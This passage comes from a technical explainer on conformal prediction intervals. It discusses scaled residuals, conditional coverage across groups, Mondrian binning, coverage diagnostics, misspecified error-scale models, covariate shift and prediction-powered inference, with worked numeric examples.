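In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) looked for a weaker guarantee that would still be useful. One candidate is 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, even though the groups aren't named in advance. A method with 99% overall coverage achieves this trivially. It misses 1% of all cases, and even if every miss falls in the same tenth of the population, that group's miss rate is 10%.

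There is essentially no way to do this with narrower intervals. A finite sample can't rule out the possibility that all the misses share some pattern of features, so the method has to allow for it. In the two-group example, the constant half-width would have to rise from 3.85 to 6.98. An analyst who finds that too wide can either assume something about the errors or choose a short list of groups in advance.

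### When one multiplier works for every case

Dewolf and colleagues give a sufficient condition for scaled intervals to have the right coverage in every group. An interval contains the truth when the scaled residual is at most t. Coverage is therefore the same in every group if scaled residuals have the same distribution in every group and the calibration data don't depend on the new case's group. Independent draws meet the second requirement. Since overall coverage is at least 90%, coverage in each group is then at least 90% too.

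The standard example is the model behind the average-width formula, y = μ(x) + σ(x)·ε, with f(x) = μ(x) and s(x) = σ(x). The scaled residual is then |ε|, whose distribution is the same at every x. The noise ε can be normal, Laplace, uniform or skewed. Exponentially distributed outcomes also fit this model, because their standard deviation equals their mean.

The condition can still hold when the two models have certain errors. s(x) can be wrong by a constant factor, and f(x) can be off-centre by an amount proportional to σ(x). A bias of the same absolute size everywhere makes coverage uneven. If the predictor in the two-group example is 1 too low for every case, and s(x) measures only the noise (1 for easy cases and 3 for hard ones), the multiplier is about 2.05. This covers 85% of the easy cases and 95% of the hard ones, because the bias is larger relative to the easy cases' noise. A residual-scale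 model trained on actual errors mostly avoids this, since its predictions include the bias. In this example, it would predict the mean absolute residuals, 1.17 for easy cases and 2.53 for hard ones, and coverage would be 91% and 89%.

Dewolf and colleagues checked their result by simulating normally distributed outcomes whose standard deviation was a tenth of their mean. They sorted the cases into three equal classes by variance and averaged coverage over 20 test sets of 1,000 cases, with a target of 90%.

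| Intervals | Overall | Low variance | Medium variance | High variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant width | 90.5% | 95.1% | 90.4% | 85.6% |
| Scaled | 90.2% | 90.5% | 90.2% | 89.8% |

Scaling removed nearly all of the gap between the classes. The remaining gap is small compared with the variation between test sets, which had a standard deviation of nearly 2 percentage points within each class. But the simulation used the true mean and standard deviation, so it illustrates the theorem without testing a trained scale.

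### Same error size, different shape

Normal and Laplace errors of the same mean size require different multipliers for the same coverage, so no single multiplier is right for both, even when s(x) is exact. Suppose half the cases have normal errors and half have Laplace errors, both with a mean absolute size of 1. The correct prediction is s(x) = 1 everywhere, so scaling makes no difference.

The last row of the table replaces the normal errors with errors of fixed size, which are always exactly +1 or −1.

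| Errors in one half | Errors in the other half | Target | Multiplier t | Coverage, first column | Coverage, second column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Laplace | 80% | 1.61 | 80% | 80% |
| Normal | Laplace | 90% | 2.16 | 91.5% | 88.5% |
| Normal | Laplace | 99% | 3.99 | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| Fixed size | Laplace | 90% | 1.61 | 100% | 80% |

For normal and Laplace errors, the mismatch is mild at a 90% target and nearly disappears at 80%, where the two distributions require almost the same multiplier. At 99% it is serious in relative terms, with misses nearly 13 times as common among the Laplace cases.

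Half of the cases have errors of fixed size and need a half-width of only 1, while the other half need 2.30. The calibrated value of 1.61 is too wide for the first half and too narrow for the second, where coverage falls to 80%. That is the lowest coverage half of the population can have when overall coverage is 90%, and it occurs even though s(x) is exact.

Cabezas and colleagues give an example in which the mean absolute deviation is constant, but some errors follow a Laplace distribution and others a bounded distribution, Beta(2, 2). If each kind makes up half of the cases, coverage at a 90% target works out to about 87% for the Laplace half and 93% for the Beta half.

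The other counterexample shows a limitation of methods that use the variance as the scale. For a feature x between 0 and 1, the outcome is drawn with equal probability from one of two normal distributions, centred on x and −x. Each has variance v − x², so the total variance is v at every x, and the best prediction is always 0. As x increases, the two centres move apart and errors close to zero become rarer. A scale based on the true variance can't adapt to this change because it is constant.

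How much coverage varies with x depends on v and on the target coverage. If v = 2, the smallest value that keeps a single peak for every x, the coverage of 90% intervals stays between 89.9% and 90.6%, but the coverage of 50% intervals falls from about 51% at x = 0 to 46% at x = 1. If v = 1, the two distributions shrink to single points at x = 1, so the errors again have a fixed size.

To look for differences in shape before relying on a single multiplier, Dewolf and colleagues suggest plotting the cumulative distribution of the scaled residuals separately for each class of calibration cases. For 90% intervals, the curves only need to agree at a height of 0.9. If the plot is unclear, they suggest resampling two classes many times and computing the difference between their 90% quantiles each time. A confidence interval for this difference that excludes zero is evidence that the two classes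 need different multipliers.

### Calibrating within bins of predicted error

If one multiplier doesn't suit every case, an analyst can calibrate separately within a few groups chosen in advance. This is Mondrian conformal prediction. A residual-scale model suggests a natural way to form the groups:

1. Choose cut-offs for s(x) using the scale split, for example the two values that divide its cases into thirds.
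2. Sort the threshold cases into these bins by their predicted error.
3. In each bin, find the absolute residual with rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where n is now the number of threshold cases in that bin.
4. Give each new case the half-width of the bin it falls into.

Coverage is then at least 90% in every bin. Within each bin, the new case is exchangeable with the threshold cases, so the usual ranking argument applies. This holds even if s(x) is inaccurate and the shape of the error distribution varies between cases. Step 3 can also use scaled residuals instead of raw ones. The guarantee still holds, and the width can vary within a bin, which avoids a sudden jump at each cut-off.

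The drawback of binning is that each bin is calibrated only on its own cases, so its coverage varies more. With 300 threshold cases and a single multiplier, realised coverage has a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points. With three bins of 100, the standard deviation of each bin's coverage is 3.0 points, and with ten bins of 30 it is about 5 points. Dewolf and colleagues add that data are often sparsest where the noise is greatest. Giving every bin the same number of cases prevents nearly empty bins, but may group the few windmills with many farmhouses.

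Small bins also make the intervals too wide. Cabezas and colleagues note that at a 95% target, a bin with fewer than 19 cases gives an infinite interval. In their benchmark, Mondrian intervals with 30 bins covered more than the target 90% of cases on the small data sets. Rounding explains much of the excess coverage. Their concrete-strength data had about 412 calibration cases, or roughly 14 per bin. The rule then uses the largest of the 14 residuals, which covers 14/15, or 93.3%, of new cases on average.

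The guarantee also applies only to the groups that s(x) defines, such as "houses with a predicted error between 20 and 40 thousand". These may not match groups like "windmills" or "houses that are truly hard to price". If s(x) can't tell easy cases from hard ones in the two-group example, every bin is half easy and half hard, and coverage within each bin is again 99.99% for the easy cases and 80% for the hard ones. Normal and Laplace cases with the same mean error size also end up in the same bin, so binning on s(x) doesn't even out their coverage.

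Tests on real data are hard to interpret because the true variance at each x is unknown. Dewolf and colleagues compared several methods on six data sets, dividing the cases into three bins by each model's own estimate of the variance. Mondrian intervals stayed close to 90% coverage in every bin, which was expected because they had been calibrated in those same bins. For methods with a single threshold, coverage was sometimes well above the target and sometimes well below it. Checking whether cases were in the right bins would require several outcomes for the same features. Without those, Dewolf and colleagues could not tell whether a coverage gap came from poor intervals or from cases in the wrong bin.

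Groups can also be formed without s(x). *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) divides the feature space into a grid of boxes, which becomes impractical with many features because most boxes are empty. Cabezas and colleagues instead train a regression tree on the residuals and calibrate within each leaf. They aim for the coarsest division in which cases in the same leaf have similar error distributions.

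The comparison covered 12 data sets and used a score that adds a penalty for misses to the interval width. A version of the tree method that also used a variance estimate beat scaled intervals on eight data sets, and 30-bin Mondrian intervals beat scaled intervals on seven. Scaled intervals scored worse than constant-width ones on four data sets, all with fewer than 5,000 cases, which suggests that a noisy scale can make intervals worse when data are limited.

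### How to measure it

Nobody can observe the coverage at a single x, because one sale gives only one hit or miss. A test set can show whether the features predict the misses. If they do, coverage must differ between cases.

Researchers usually compute coverage within groups, often clusters of cases with similar features, and average the absolute gaps from the target. The groups must be large, because in a group of 100 cases, sampling error alone produces an average gap of about 2.4 percentage points at a 90% target. The clusters may also be unrelated to how hard the cases are to predict.

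Worst-slab coverage is the lowest coverage found in any slice of the data that contains at least a set share of the cases, such as 10%. The search projects the features onto many random directions and checks slices along each one. The lowest of many noisy estimates is usually too low, so the measure tends to fall below the target even when true coverage is on target in every slice.

Braun and colleagues propose a better measure in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*. They set Z = 1 for each test case whose interval contains the true value and Z = 0 otherwise, then train a classifier h(x) to predict Z from the features. If coverage is 90% everywhere, no classifier can beat a constant prediction of 0.9. Their metric, the excess risk of the target coverage (ERT), measures how much the classifier improves on that constant prediction.

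With squared loss, the calculation is short. If the true coverage at x is p, the constant has an expected loss of (0.9 − p)² + p(1 − p), and the classifier has (h − p)² + p(1 − p). The difference is

(0.9 − p)² − (h − p)².

This is at most (0.9 − p)², and equals it when h = p. Averaged over x, the metric is therefore a lower bound on the mean squared gap in coverage, apart from sampling error. A weak classifier can make the metric understate the gap but not systematically overstate it, provided that the classifier scores only cases it wasn't trained on. Braun and colleagues use cross-validation to ensure this.

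They recommend a version that estimates the mean absolute gap instead. It scores Z − 0.9 where the classifier predicts coverage above 90%, and 0.9 − Z where it predicts coverage below. The classifier then only has to predict correctly whether coverage at each x is above or below 90%, which takes less data than estimating p. In the two-group example, the true mean absolute gap for constant-width intervals is 0.10, because coverage is about 10 points too high for half the cases and 10 points too low for the rest.

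A simulation with eight features, only one of which affected the noise, shows how much the choice of measure matters. Braun and colleagues compared constant-width intervals with perfect ones on 1,500 test cases:

| Measure | Constant width | Perfect intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute gap, ERT (true values 0.098 and 0) | 0.091 | −0.005 |
| Average gap across clusters | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Worst-slab coverage (target 90%) | 74% | 79% |

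Clustering hardly distinguished between the two, and worst-slab coverage suggested a serious failure in both. The ERT was close to the truth both times. On eight real data sets, the clustering approach detected on average only 34% of the largest gap that any classifier found. LightGBM, a fast boosted-tree method that Braun and colleagues suggest as the default, detected 69%.

### What the benchmarks found

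Braun and colleagues then used the ERT to compare conformal methods. Scaling by a learned standard deviation reduced the estimated coverage gap on all six data sets with a single outcome. The figures are averages over ten runs with a 90% coverage target.

| Data set | Gap, constant width | Gap, scaled | Width, constant | Width, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ailerons | 4.6 points | 1.8 points | 1.39 | 1.35 |
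| bank8FM | 9.8 points | 1.4 points | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| cpu-act | 9.6 points | 3.7 points | 1.14 | 1.13 |
| house-8L | 5.8 points | 2.2 points | 1.63 | 1.62 |
| miami | 8.4 points | 3.3 points | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| sulfur | 5.3 points | 4.7 points | 1.49 | 1.43 |

The average gap fell from 7.2 to 2.8 points. The scaled intervals were also slightly narrower on five of the data sets, but 12% wider on bank8FM. Scaling sometimes helps very little, as on the sulfur data. The ERT tends to underestimate, so the true gaps may be somewhat larger.

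Zhou and colleagues also train a classifier to predict hits and misses, but they calculate the gap differently. Their Conditional Validity Index is the average distance between the predicted coverage and the target. Random error in the classifier adds to this distance, so the index can be positive even if the true coverage is 90% everywhere. To limit the problem, they adjust the predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies and average the results over five random splits of the data. They advise evaluating on at least 400 cases, based on simulations with known true coverage.

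Their index separates undercoverage from overcoverage, as the ERT can. When overall coverage is exactly on target, the two parts are equal, so knowing how the undercoverage is distributed is more useful. Zhou and colleagues report the share of cases with too little coverage and their average shortfall. The two-group example shows why both are necessary. With constant-width intervals, the mean absolute gap is 10 points when half of the cases are hard and 8.4 points when a tenth are, even though coverage of the hard cases falls from 80% to 48%.

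Zhou and colleagues found that scaling raised worst-slab coverage on each of nine real data sets with a 90% target. This coverage ranged from 44% to 74% with a constant width and from 67% to 80% with scaling. The largest improvement, from 44% to 80%, was on health spending data, where the scaled intervals were also a third shorter on average. All the scaled results are below 90%, but that alone is weak evidence of a remaining problem, since perfect intervals scored only 79% in Braun and colleagues' simulation.

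The data on hourly bicycle rentals show the limits of scaling more clearly. Constant-width intervals had about the right coverage overall, but they covered too many cases at night and too few during commuting hours, when coverage fell below 60% on days warmer than 20°C. Scaling reduced this shortfall but didn't eliminate it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a simple adjustment for variance doesn't fully capture how temperature and time of day combine. Conformalized quantile regression had the most even coverage across the day and ranked first on their index, ahead of scaling.

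An analyst can use such a ranking to choose a method, but the exact guarantee of overall coverage no longer holds if the same labels are later used to calibrate the intervals. This had little effect on coverage in Zhou and colleagues' tests. They retrained each selected method on all the non-test data, including the cases used to select it, and its average coverage on the test cases was between 89.5% and 91.1% on every data set.

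Braun and colleagues point out that the classifier can also be useful even if the intervals aren't changed. Its prediction h(x) estimates the coverage for a particular case, so a user could relabel a nominal 90% interval for a rush-hour forecast as, say, a 70% interval.

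## When the predicted error size is wrong

Calibration keeps overall coverage at 90% even with a poor residual-scale model, but the misses concentrate where s(x) is too small relative to the actual errors. If the error distribution has the same shape at every x, a single formula gives the coverage at each x.

Let σ(x) be the true scale of the errors at x, such as their standard deviation, and let F(u) be the probability that an absolute error is at most u·σ(x). For normal errors, F(1.645) = 0.90. The interval f(x) ± t·s(x) contains the true value when the absolute error is at most t·s(x). Dividing both sides by σ(x) gives

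coverage at x = F( t·s(x)/σ(x) ).

With a large threshold split, calibration sets t so that the average of this expression over all cases equals 1 − α. As before, a constant factor in s(x) cancels, so only relative mistakes matter. If s(x)/σ(x) is lower for windmills than for most other properties, the windmills' intervals are too short.

This cancellation requires dividing the error by s(x). Dewolf and colleagues multiplied the true standard deviation by 5 in simulated data. This did not affect the conditional coverage of scaled intervals, but it spoiled the conditional coverage of intervals calibrated with the score from conformalized quantile regression. That method corrects the width by adding a constant, which can't undo a multiplication.

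*Conformal Prediction for Spatially Dependent Data via Sequential Whitening* (Sen and Saha, 2026) proves a version of the formula for predictions at places on a map. The scale comes from a model of how errors at nearby places vary together. For normal errors and a 90% target, coverage at a place approaches F(1.645/κ) as the calibration set grows, where κ is the size of the scaled errors there relative to those in the calibration data. Coverage is too low where κ is above 1 and too high where it is below 1.

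The table shows how sensitive coverage is to interval width. The first column gives the actual half-width as a percentage of the half-width that would achieve the target coverage.

| Half-width, relative to the correct one | Normal errors, 90% target | Laplace errors, 90% target | Normal errors, 99% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58.9% | 68.4% | 80.2% |
| 80% | 81.2% | 84.2% | 96.1% |
| 90% | 86.1% | 87.4% | 98.0% |
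| 110% | 93.0% | 92.1% | 99.5% |
| 150% | 98.6% | 96.8% | 99.99% |

For normal errors, making an interval 20% too short nearly doubles the miss rate at a 90% target and nearly quadruples it at 99%.

### Compressed, exaggerated and reversed scales

In the two-group example, the true scale is 1 for easy cases and 3 for hard ones, and each group is half of the population. The table shows the formula's results for five versions of s(x) at a 90% target.

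| Scale | s(x), easy and hard | Multiplier t | Half-width, easy | Half-width, hard | Average half-width | Coverage, easy | Coverage, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 and 3 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 4.93 | 3.29 | 90% | 90% |
| Compressed | 1 and 2 | 2.09 | 2.09 | 4.18 | 3.14 | 96.3% | 83.6% |
| Constant | 1 and 1 | 3.85 | 3.85 | 3.85 | 3.85 | 99.99% | 80% |
| Exaggerated | 1 and 5 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 6.77 | 4.06 | 82.4% | 97.6% |
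| Reversed | 3 and 1 | 3.84 | 11.5 | 3.84 | 7.69 | 100% | 80% |

The compressed scale ranks the cases correctly but understates the difference between them. This is probably a common mistake, since regularization, smoothing and added constants all pull predictions towards the average. It makes coverage less even, but the average interval is 5% shorter than with the correct scale. An analyst who compares models only by average width would therefore choose the worse one.

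A score that also penalizes misses avoids this problem. The interval score for a 90% interval is its width plus 20 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it. The correct scale has the lowest, and therefore best, expected score at 8.25, compared with 8.64 for the compressed scale and 10.53 for the constant one.

The effect of a wrong scale on coverage also depends on the coverage target. Laplante (2026), in *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores*, proves a limit, for any target, on the gap between coverage at x and overall coverage. For independent draws from one population, the gap is at most the largest vertical distance between the cumulative distribution curve of scaled residuals at x and that of scaled residuals overall. With the compressed scale, this distance is 9.7 percentage points, and the coverage gap reaches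 it at a target of about 68%. At a 99% target, the gap is about 1 point, but misses are roughly 40 times as common among hard cases as among easy ones.

With the exaggerated scale, the misses fall on the easy cases instead. The average interval is even wider than the constant-width one, because the intervals for hard cases are far wider than necessary.

A reversed scale can arise when s is trained on the predictor's own training residuals, as in the linear regression that fitted its only windmill too closely. In the table, the reversed scale covers the hard cases no worse than a constant width does, but only because hard cases are half of the population, and coverage of half the population can't fall below 80% at this target. If hard cases are a tenth of the population, the reversed scale covers 20% of them, compared with 48% for a constant width.

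### Predictions near zero

A flexible scale model may predict almost no error for some kind of case because the predictor happened to be nearly right on the few such cases in the scale split. Dividing by a tiny s(x) then produces very large scaled residuals on new cases of that kind. The effect on t depends on how common these cases are.

Suppose s(x) is exact in the two-group example except for a random 5% of cases, where it is 100 times too small. The intervals can reach the 90% target while covering almost none of those cases, so the multiplier rises only from 1.64 to 1.93. Coverage is 1.5% for the affected cases and 94.7% for the rest. If the mistake affects 15% of cases, the intervals must cover some of them to reach the target. The multiplier then rises to 43, which makes the intervals for the unaffected cases 26 times as wide as they should be.

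*SimplexUQ* (You, Shi and Ou, 2026) proves that coverage of a small hard group can fall to zero without affecting overall coverage. In its construction, errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for easy cases and between 0 and 2 for hard ones. The predicted scale is 1 for easy cases, but overfitting has reduced it to a small number for hard ones. If 5% of cases are hard and their scale is 0.1, coverage is 94.5% for the easy cases and 4.7% for the hard ones. If their scale is 0.01, coverage of the hard cases drops below 0.5%. Overall coverage is exactly 90% with either scale.

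A scale that is far too large for a few cases does less harm to coverage but can greatly increase the average width. If s(x) is 100 times too large for a random 1% of cases, t barely changes, but the average half-width rises from 3.29 to 6.53. Messoudi and colleagues use the median width as their main measure because it is robust to extreme outliers. On their California housing data, the scaled 90% intervals had a median width of 0.28, but the mean width had a standard deviation of 69 across five runs, so at least one run must have produced some extremely wide intervals.

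### Simulated mistakes

Dewolf and colleagues tested what happens when the scale is wrong, using simulated data with known variance. As they added more random noise to the true standard deviation, the coverage of the scaled intervals became uneven.

Even moderate noise in s(x) noticeably affects coverage. If the errors are normal and s(x) has a random relative error of 15%, coverage after calibration is about 85% where s(x) is 15% too low and 95% where it is 15% too high.

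Their second experiment copied a mistake they had seen in trained models. Most methods estimated the variance about right where the noise was high, but often gave similarly high estimates where it was low. To imitate this, they replaced the true variance σ² with

5(σ² − 0.5)² + 0.5.

This estimate is correct when the true variance is 0.5 and too high when the true variance is far from that. As a result, cases with medium true variance got the lowest estimates, and cases with low and high true variance were mixed together in the other two classes. The table shows average coverage over 20 test sets of 1,000 cases, with a target of 90%.

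| Intervals | Overall | Low estimated variance | Medium estimated variance | High estimated variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant width | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Scaled | 90.5% | 88.6% | 89.7% | 93.1% |

The scaled intervals covered too few of the cases whose variance estimates were roughly right. Other cases had inflated variance estimates, which made their scaled residuals smaller and so lowered the multiplier used for every case.

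The even coverage of the constant-width intervals is misleading. With cases grouped by true variance, coverage for the same kind of interval differed clearly between groups. Grouping by the faulty estimates mixed low-noise and high-noise cases, so these differences averaged out. Dewolf and colleagues distinguish misspecification, where the intervals use the wrong scale, from contamination, where cases are in the wrong groups. When the scale also defines the groups, both happen together.

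### A bound on the coverage error

The formula also shows how accurate s(x) has to be. You and colleagues turn it into a bound on the coverage error at every x. *SimplexUQ* is a benchmark for predictions made up of shares that add to one, such as the mix of cell types in a tissue sample, but the theorem applies to any non-negative measure of error. It uses four quantities:

- ε is the largest relative error in s(x), so s(x) is always within a fraction ε of σ(x).
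- η is the largest possible difference between t and q, the multiplier that would be right for a perfect scale.
- ρ is the largest difference, near q, between the distribution of |error|/σ(x) at any x and a common reference distribution.
- L is the maximum slope of these distribution functions near q.

Coverage at every x is then within

ρ + L·(η + (q + η)·ε)

of the target, provided that the new case is independent of the data used to set s and t. The proof starts from the fact that coverage at x is the distribution function evaluated at t·s(x)/σ(x). This point is at most η + (q + η)·ε away from q. Multiplying by the slope L converts that distance into coverage, and ρ accounts for differences in shape. Coverage at any two values of x can therefore differ by at most twice the bound.

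The bound is fairly tight for small errors in the predicted scale. With normal errors, an exact multiplier and a scale that is at most 10% wrong, the bound on coverage error is 4.4 percentage points at a 90% target, and the actual worst case is 3.9. For the compressed scale, the best rescaling gives predictions of 1.2 and 2.4, each within 20% of the truth. The bound is then about 13 points, but the actual error is about 6.

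Because ε is the worst relative error anywhere, a badly wrong prediction for one kind of case makes the bound useless for all the others. Analysts also don't know σ(x), so they can't use the theorem to certify a particular set of intervals. The theorem still separates the possible causes of poor coverage. More threshold cases reduce η and a better residual-scale model reduces ε, but neither affects ρ.

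### When the mix of cases changes

The mix of easy and hard cases may change after calibration. If each group's errors keep the same size and shape, its coverage stays the same, and the new overall coverage is the average of the group coverages, weighted by the new mix.

| Scale | Overall coverage, 50% hard | Overall coverage, 90% hard | Overall coverage, 10% hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 90% | 90% |
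| Compressed | 90% | 84.9% | 95.1% |
| Constant | 90% | 82.0% | 98.0% |
| Exaggerated | 90% | 96.1% | 83.9% |

A compressed scale gives only part of the protection of a correct one. With an exaggerated scale, coverage falls when the new cases are easier than the old ones, which users may not expect.

If the new mix of cases is known, reweighting the threshold cases can restore overall coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of two groups whose errors differ in size. If the group with small errors is over-represented among the threshold cases, the calibrated quantile is too low for the new population. To correct this, each threshold case gets a weight equal to its group's share of the new cases divided by that group's share of the threshold cases. If hard cases rise from half of the population to nine-tenths, they get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and easy cases get 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.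 The weighted 90% quantile of the scaled residuals then replaces the ordinary one. With the compressed scale, t rises from 2.09 to 2.40, which gives 98.4% coverage for the easy cases, 89.1% for the hard ones and 90% overall.

Because the weights are uneven, 1,000 threshold cases are only about as informative as 610 equally weighted ones. With many features, the analyst has to estimate the frequency ratio, and errors in that estimate affect coverage. Weighted conformal prediction has become the standard tool for this problem, according to Pournaderi (2026) in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*. The method assumes that only the mix of features has changed and that outcomes for any given x still follow the same distribution.

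The weights also have to be frequency ratios. You et al. tested a rule that instead weighted calibration cases by the inverse of their local error scale. Its average coverage on six real tasks ranged from 13% to 77%, against a target of 90%.

Neither a correct scale nor reweighting helps if the errors grow. If the housing market becomes more volatile and every σ(x) rises by 25%, all intervals are 80% as wide as they should be, and coverage falls to 81% for every kind of house. But because the change is the same everywhere, a new multiplier calculated from recent sales corrects it completely.

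### Inputs unlike any in the data

Reweighting requires some labelled cases of every relevant kind. If the data contain nothing larger than a farmhouse, both f and s have to extrapolate to a castle, and there are no past errors on similar buildings to check how well they do it.

The value of s(x) there depends largely on the type of model. A regression tree or random forest averages past absolute residuals, so its prediction for the castle can't exceed the largest one in its training data. If the castle's errors are typically five times as large as predicted, a nominal 90% interval contains the price only 26% of the time. A linear model continues its trend, so it may predict a huge or negative error size. A model of the log residual can go wrong much faster. If it has learned that errors double with every extra 100 square metres, it predicts an error about 1,000 times as large for a house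 that is 1,000 square metres larger.

Errors can grow outside the data even if the noise doesn't. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a straight line fitted to a sine curve with constant noise. The error size then varies with x only because of the predictor's bias. A residual-scale model can learn this pattern where there are labelled cases, but not beyond them, where the line and the curve may move further apart.

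One precaution is to make the scale increase with distance from the training data. In their nearest-neighbour work, Papadopoulos and colleagues divided the absolute error by γ + λ or by exp(γλ), where λ measures how far a case is from its neighbours and γ is a constant. This gives wider intervals to cases far from their neighbours. However, the calibration cases are mostly close to the training data, so they provide little evidence of how fast the width should grow at great distances.

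Giving more weight to calibration cases near the new one doesn't solve the problem either. Sen and Saha point out that strongly localized weighting produces an infinite interval when too few calibration cases are nearby. Such an interval is valid, but a user learns from it only that there is too little relevant data.

Sen and Saha also show that intervals can fail even when the scale is exactly right. In their example, 100 labelled places form two distant clusters, and errors within a cluster are strongly correlated. If all the calibration cases are in one cluster and the new case is in the other, scaled intervals cover too few true values, even though the mean and covariance are known. The calibration errors tend to be large or small together, so they are closer to one observation than to many independent ones. Sen and Saha solve this by predicting each error from the fitting data and the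 calibration errors before it in a fixed order, then calibrating on the part of each error that the prediction misses. This restores exact coverage if the model of the correlations is correct and the errors follow a normal distribution or a related one.

### Checking the scale

A simple test is to sort held-out labelled cases by s(x), divide them into a few bins and compare the average scaled residuals. With a good scale, the averages are about equal. In the two-group example, the compressed scale gives averages of 0.80 for the easy cases and 1.20 for the hard ones. The exaggerated scale gives 0.80 and 0.48, and the reversed one gives 0.27 and 2.39. With 50 normally distributed errors in a bin, the average has a relative standard error of about 11%, so this test can detect the compression but not a mistake of a few percent in the scale.

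Bins based on s(x) can't reveal differences that s misses, so the analyst should repeat the comparison with groups based on features such as property type or district. The classifier of hits and misses that Braun and colleagues proposed can search for a pattern without predefined groups, but it needs more data.

Sen and Saha suggest a similar check for regions on a map. They compute the root mean square of the scaled errors on held-out cases from one region and compare it with the multiplier in use. For the hard cases under the compressed scale, the root mean square is 1.5 and the multiplier is 2.09, so the estimated coverage is F(2.09/1.5), or 83.6%, which matches the true coverage. With 50 cases, this estimate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, compared with about 5 for counting misses. The smaller standard error depends on knowing the shape of the error distribution.

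### Repairing the scale

A floor on s(x) prevents the worst effects of near-zero predictions. When s(x) was 100 times too small for 15% of the cases, the multiplier was 43. Replacing every prediction below 0.5 with 0.5 reduces the multiplier to 2.2, while a floor of 0.1, which is 5% of the average scale, reduces it to 6.6. But a floor doesn't make the affected predictions accurate. Even with a floor of 0.5, coverage is 72% for the affected easy cases and 28% for the affected hard ones. A high floor also widens the intervals for cases that really are easy.

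Adding a constant to s(x) protects against small values too, but it changes every prediction. The review *Conformal Prediction* (2020) describes the constant as a sensitivity parameter that regulates the effect of scaling. When it is very large, the intervals have almost constant width. Adding γ is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to shrinking the predictions towards their mean m:

w·s(x) + (1 − w)·m, with w = m/(m + γ).

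Shrinkage helps when the predictions vary too much. Moving the exaggerated scale of 1 and 5 a quarter of the way towards its mean gives 1.5 and 4.5, which are in the correct ratio of 1 to 3. But applying the same shrinkage to the correct scale gives 1.25 and 2.75, which lowers coverage of the hard cases to 85%.

The analyst can estimate how much to shrink s(x) by regressing absolute residuals on it, using cases that neither f nor s was trained on. A slope close to 1 and an intercept close to 0 suggest that a scale trained to predict the mean absolute residual needs no adjustment. A slope of 0.5 means the predictions differ from each other twice as much as they should. If random error in s(x) is the only problem, the expected slope is the true variance of the error sizes divided by the variance of the predictions. For example, if true error sizes vary by 30% and the random error is 15%, the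 best weight w is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.0225), or 0.8. If both are 20%, w is 0.5.

The fitted line can replace s(x). In the two-group example, this fully corrects the compressed, exaggerated and reversed scales, because a straight line can pass through both group averages. When there are many kinds of case, the line corrects only the overall spread or direction of the predictions. It can't predict different error sizes for windmills and flats if s(x) is the same for both, and it may need a floor to stay positive. The cases used to fit the line can't also be used to set t, for the reasons given under "Which data may train the residual-scale model".

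A smoother residual-scale model, such as a tree with larger leaves or an average over more neighbours, has less random error in its predictions because each one depends on more residuals. But smoothing also blurs real differences between cases. Suppose half of the cases averaged for a prediction are easy and half are hard. The predicted mean absolute residual is then 1.60 for both, instead of 0.80 for the easy cases and 2.39 for the hard ones. If most other predictions are right, so that t hardly changes, coverage is about 99.9% for the easy cases and 73% for the hard ones.

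If every predicted error size is too small by the same factor, the simplest repair is to recalibrate t with new labels. If only some are too small, recalibrating t restores overall coverage but leaves it uneven across cases. Using separate multipliers for groups of cases can even it out, as described in the section on easy and hard cases, but each group needs enough labels of its own.

Laplante proposes a more flexible correction, which uses another model to estimate the full distribution of the score at each x and replaces each score with its estimated percentile in that distribution. If 95% of windmills have scaled residuals below 4, for example, a windmill with a scaled residual of 4 gets a new score of 0.95. Calibration then uses the new scores in the usual way, so overall coverage still holds. This method can correct for differences in the distribution's shape as well as its size, and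 in Laplante's experiments it matched or outperformed many existing methods. But estimating a whole distribution at each x takes more data than estimating one typical error size, and how even the coverage is across x depends on how accurate that estimate is.

Some failures come from the predictor itself. In a simulation by You and colleagues, the predictor's bias varied with its output, and neither scaling nor separate calibration within groups fully evened out the coverage. If large coverage gaps remain after both, they recommend investigating the predictor or the way the error is measured. They also advise repeating the checks after any substantial change to the predictor, because the old scale may not fit the new errors.

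## Confidence intervals for an average

Suppose a city wants to know the average value of its 10,000 houses. It has a model's estimate f(x) for each house, but can pay surveyors to value only some. A surveyor's valuation is the true label y. The city needs one confidence interval for the average rather than a prediction interval for each house.

If the errors are independent and centred on zero, and a residual-scale model predicts their spread correctly, it can show how far the average estimate might be from the true average without any new labels. Suppose the model correctly predicts that errors have a standard deviation of 1 for each of 10,000 houses. The sum of the errors then has a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100, so their average has a standard deviation of 100/10,000 = 0.01. The 95% interval is the average estimate plus or minus about 0.02.

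Even a small bias can make this interval miss the true average almost always. If the estimates are 0.1 too low on average, the true average is about ten standard deviations above the average estimate. The bias barely changes the residual-scale model's output, because it raises the root mean square error only from 1 to 1.005. It also has little effect on a 90% prediction interval for a single house, whose coverage falls to 89.8%. But averaging reduces independent errors without reducing a shared bias, so with a million houses the interval would shrink to ±0.002 while the bias stayed at 0.1.

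### Correcting the average with random labels

The shortcut fails because s(x) contains no information about the sign of the errors. The true average equals the average estimate plus the average signed residual, y − f(x). The city can calculate the average estimate exactly, but it needs labels to estimate the average residual.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and three co-authors introduced in 2023, estimates the second part from a random sample. Surveyors value 1,000 houses chosen at random, and the city adds the average residual of these houses to the average of all 10,000 estimates. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 1, the 95% interval is about ±0.06. That is three times as wide as the shortcut's interval, but the correction removes a shared bias of 0.1 because the bias appears in the sampled residuals. The interval is still much narrower than one from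 averaging the 1,000 valuations without a model, which would be about ±0.3 if house values had five times the standard deviation of the residuals.

### Labelling hard cases more often

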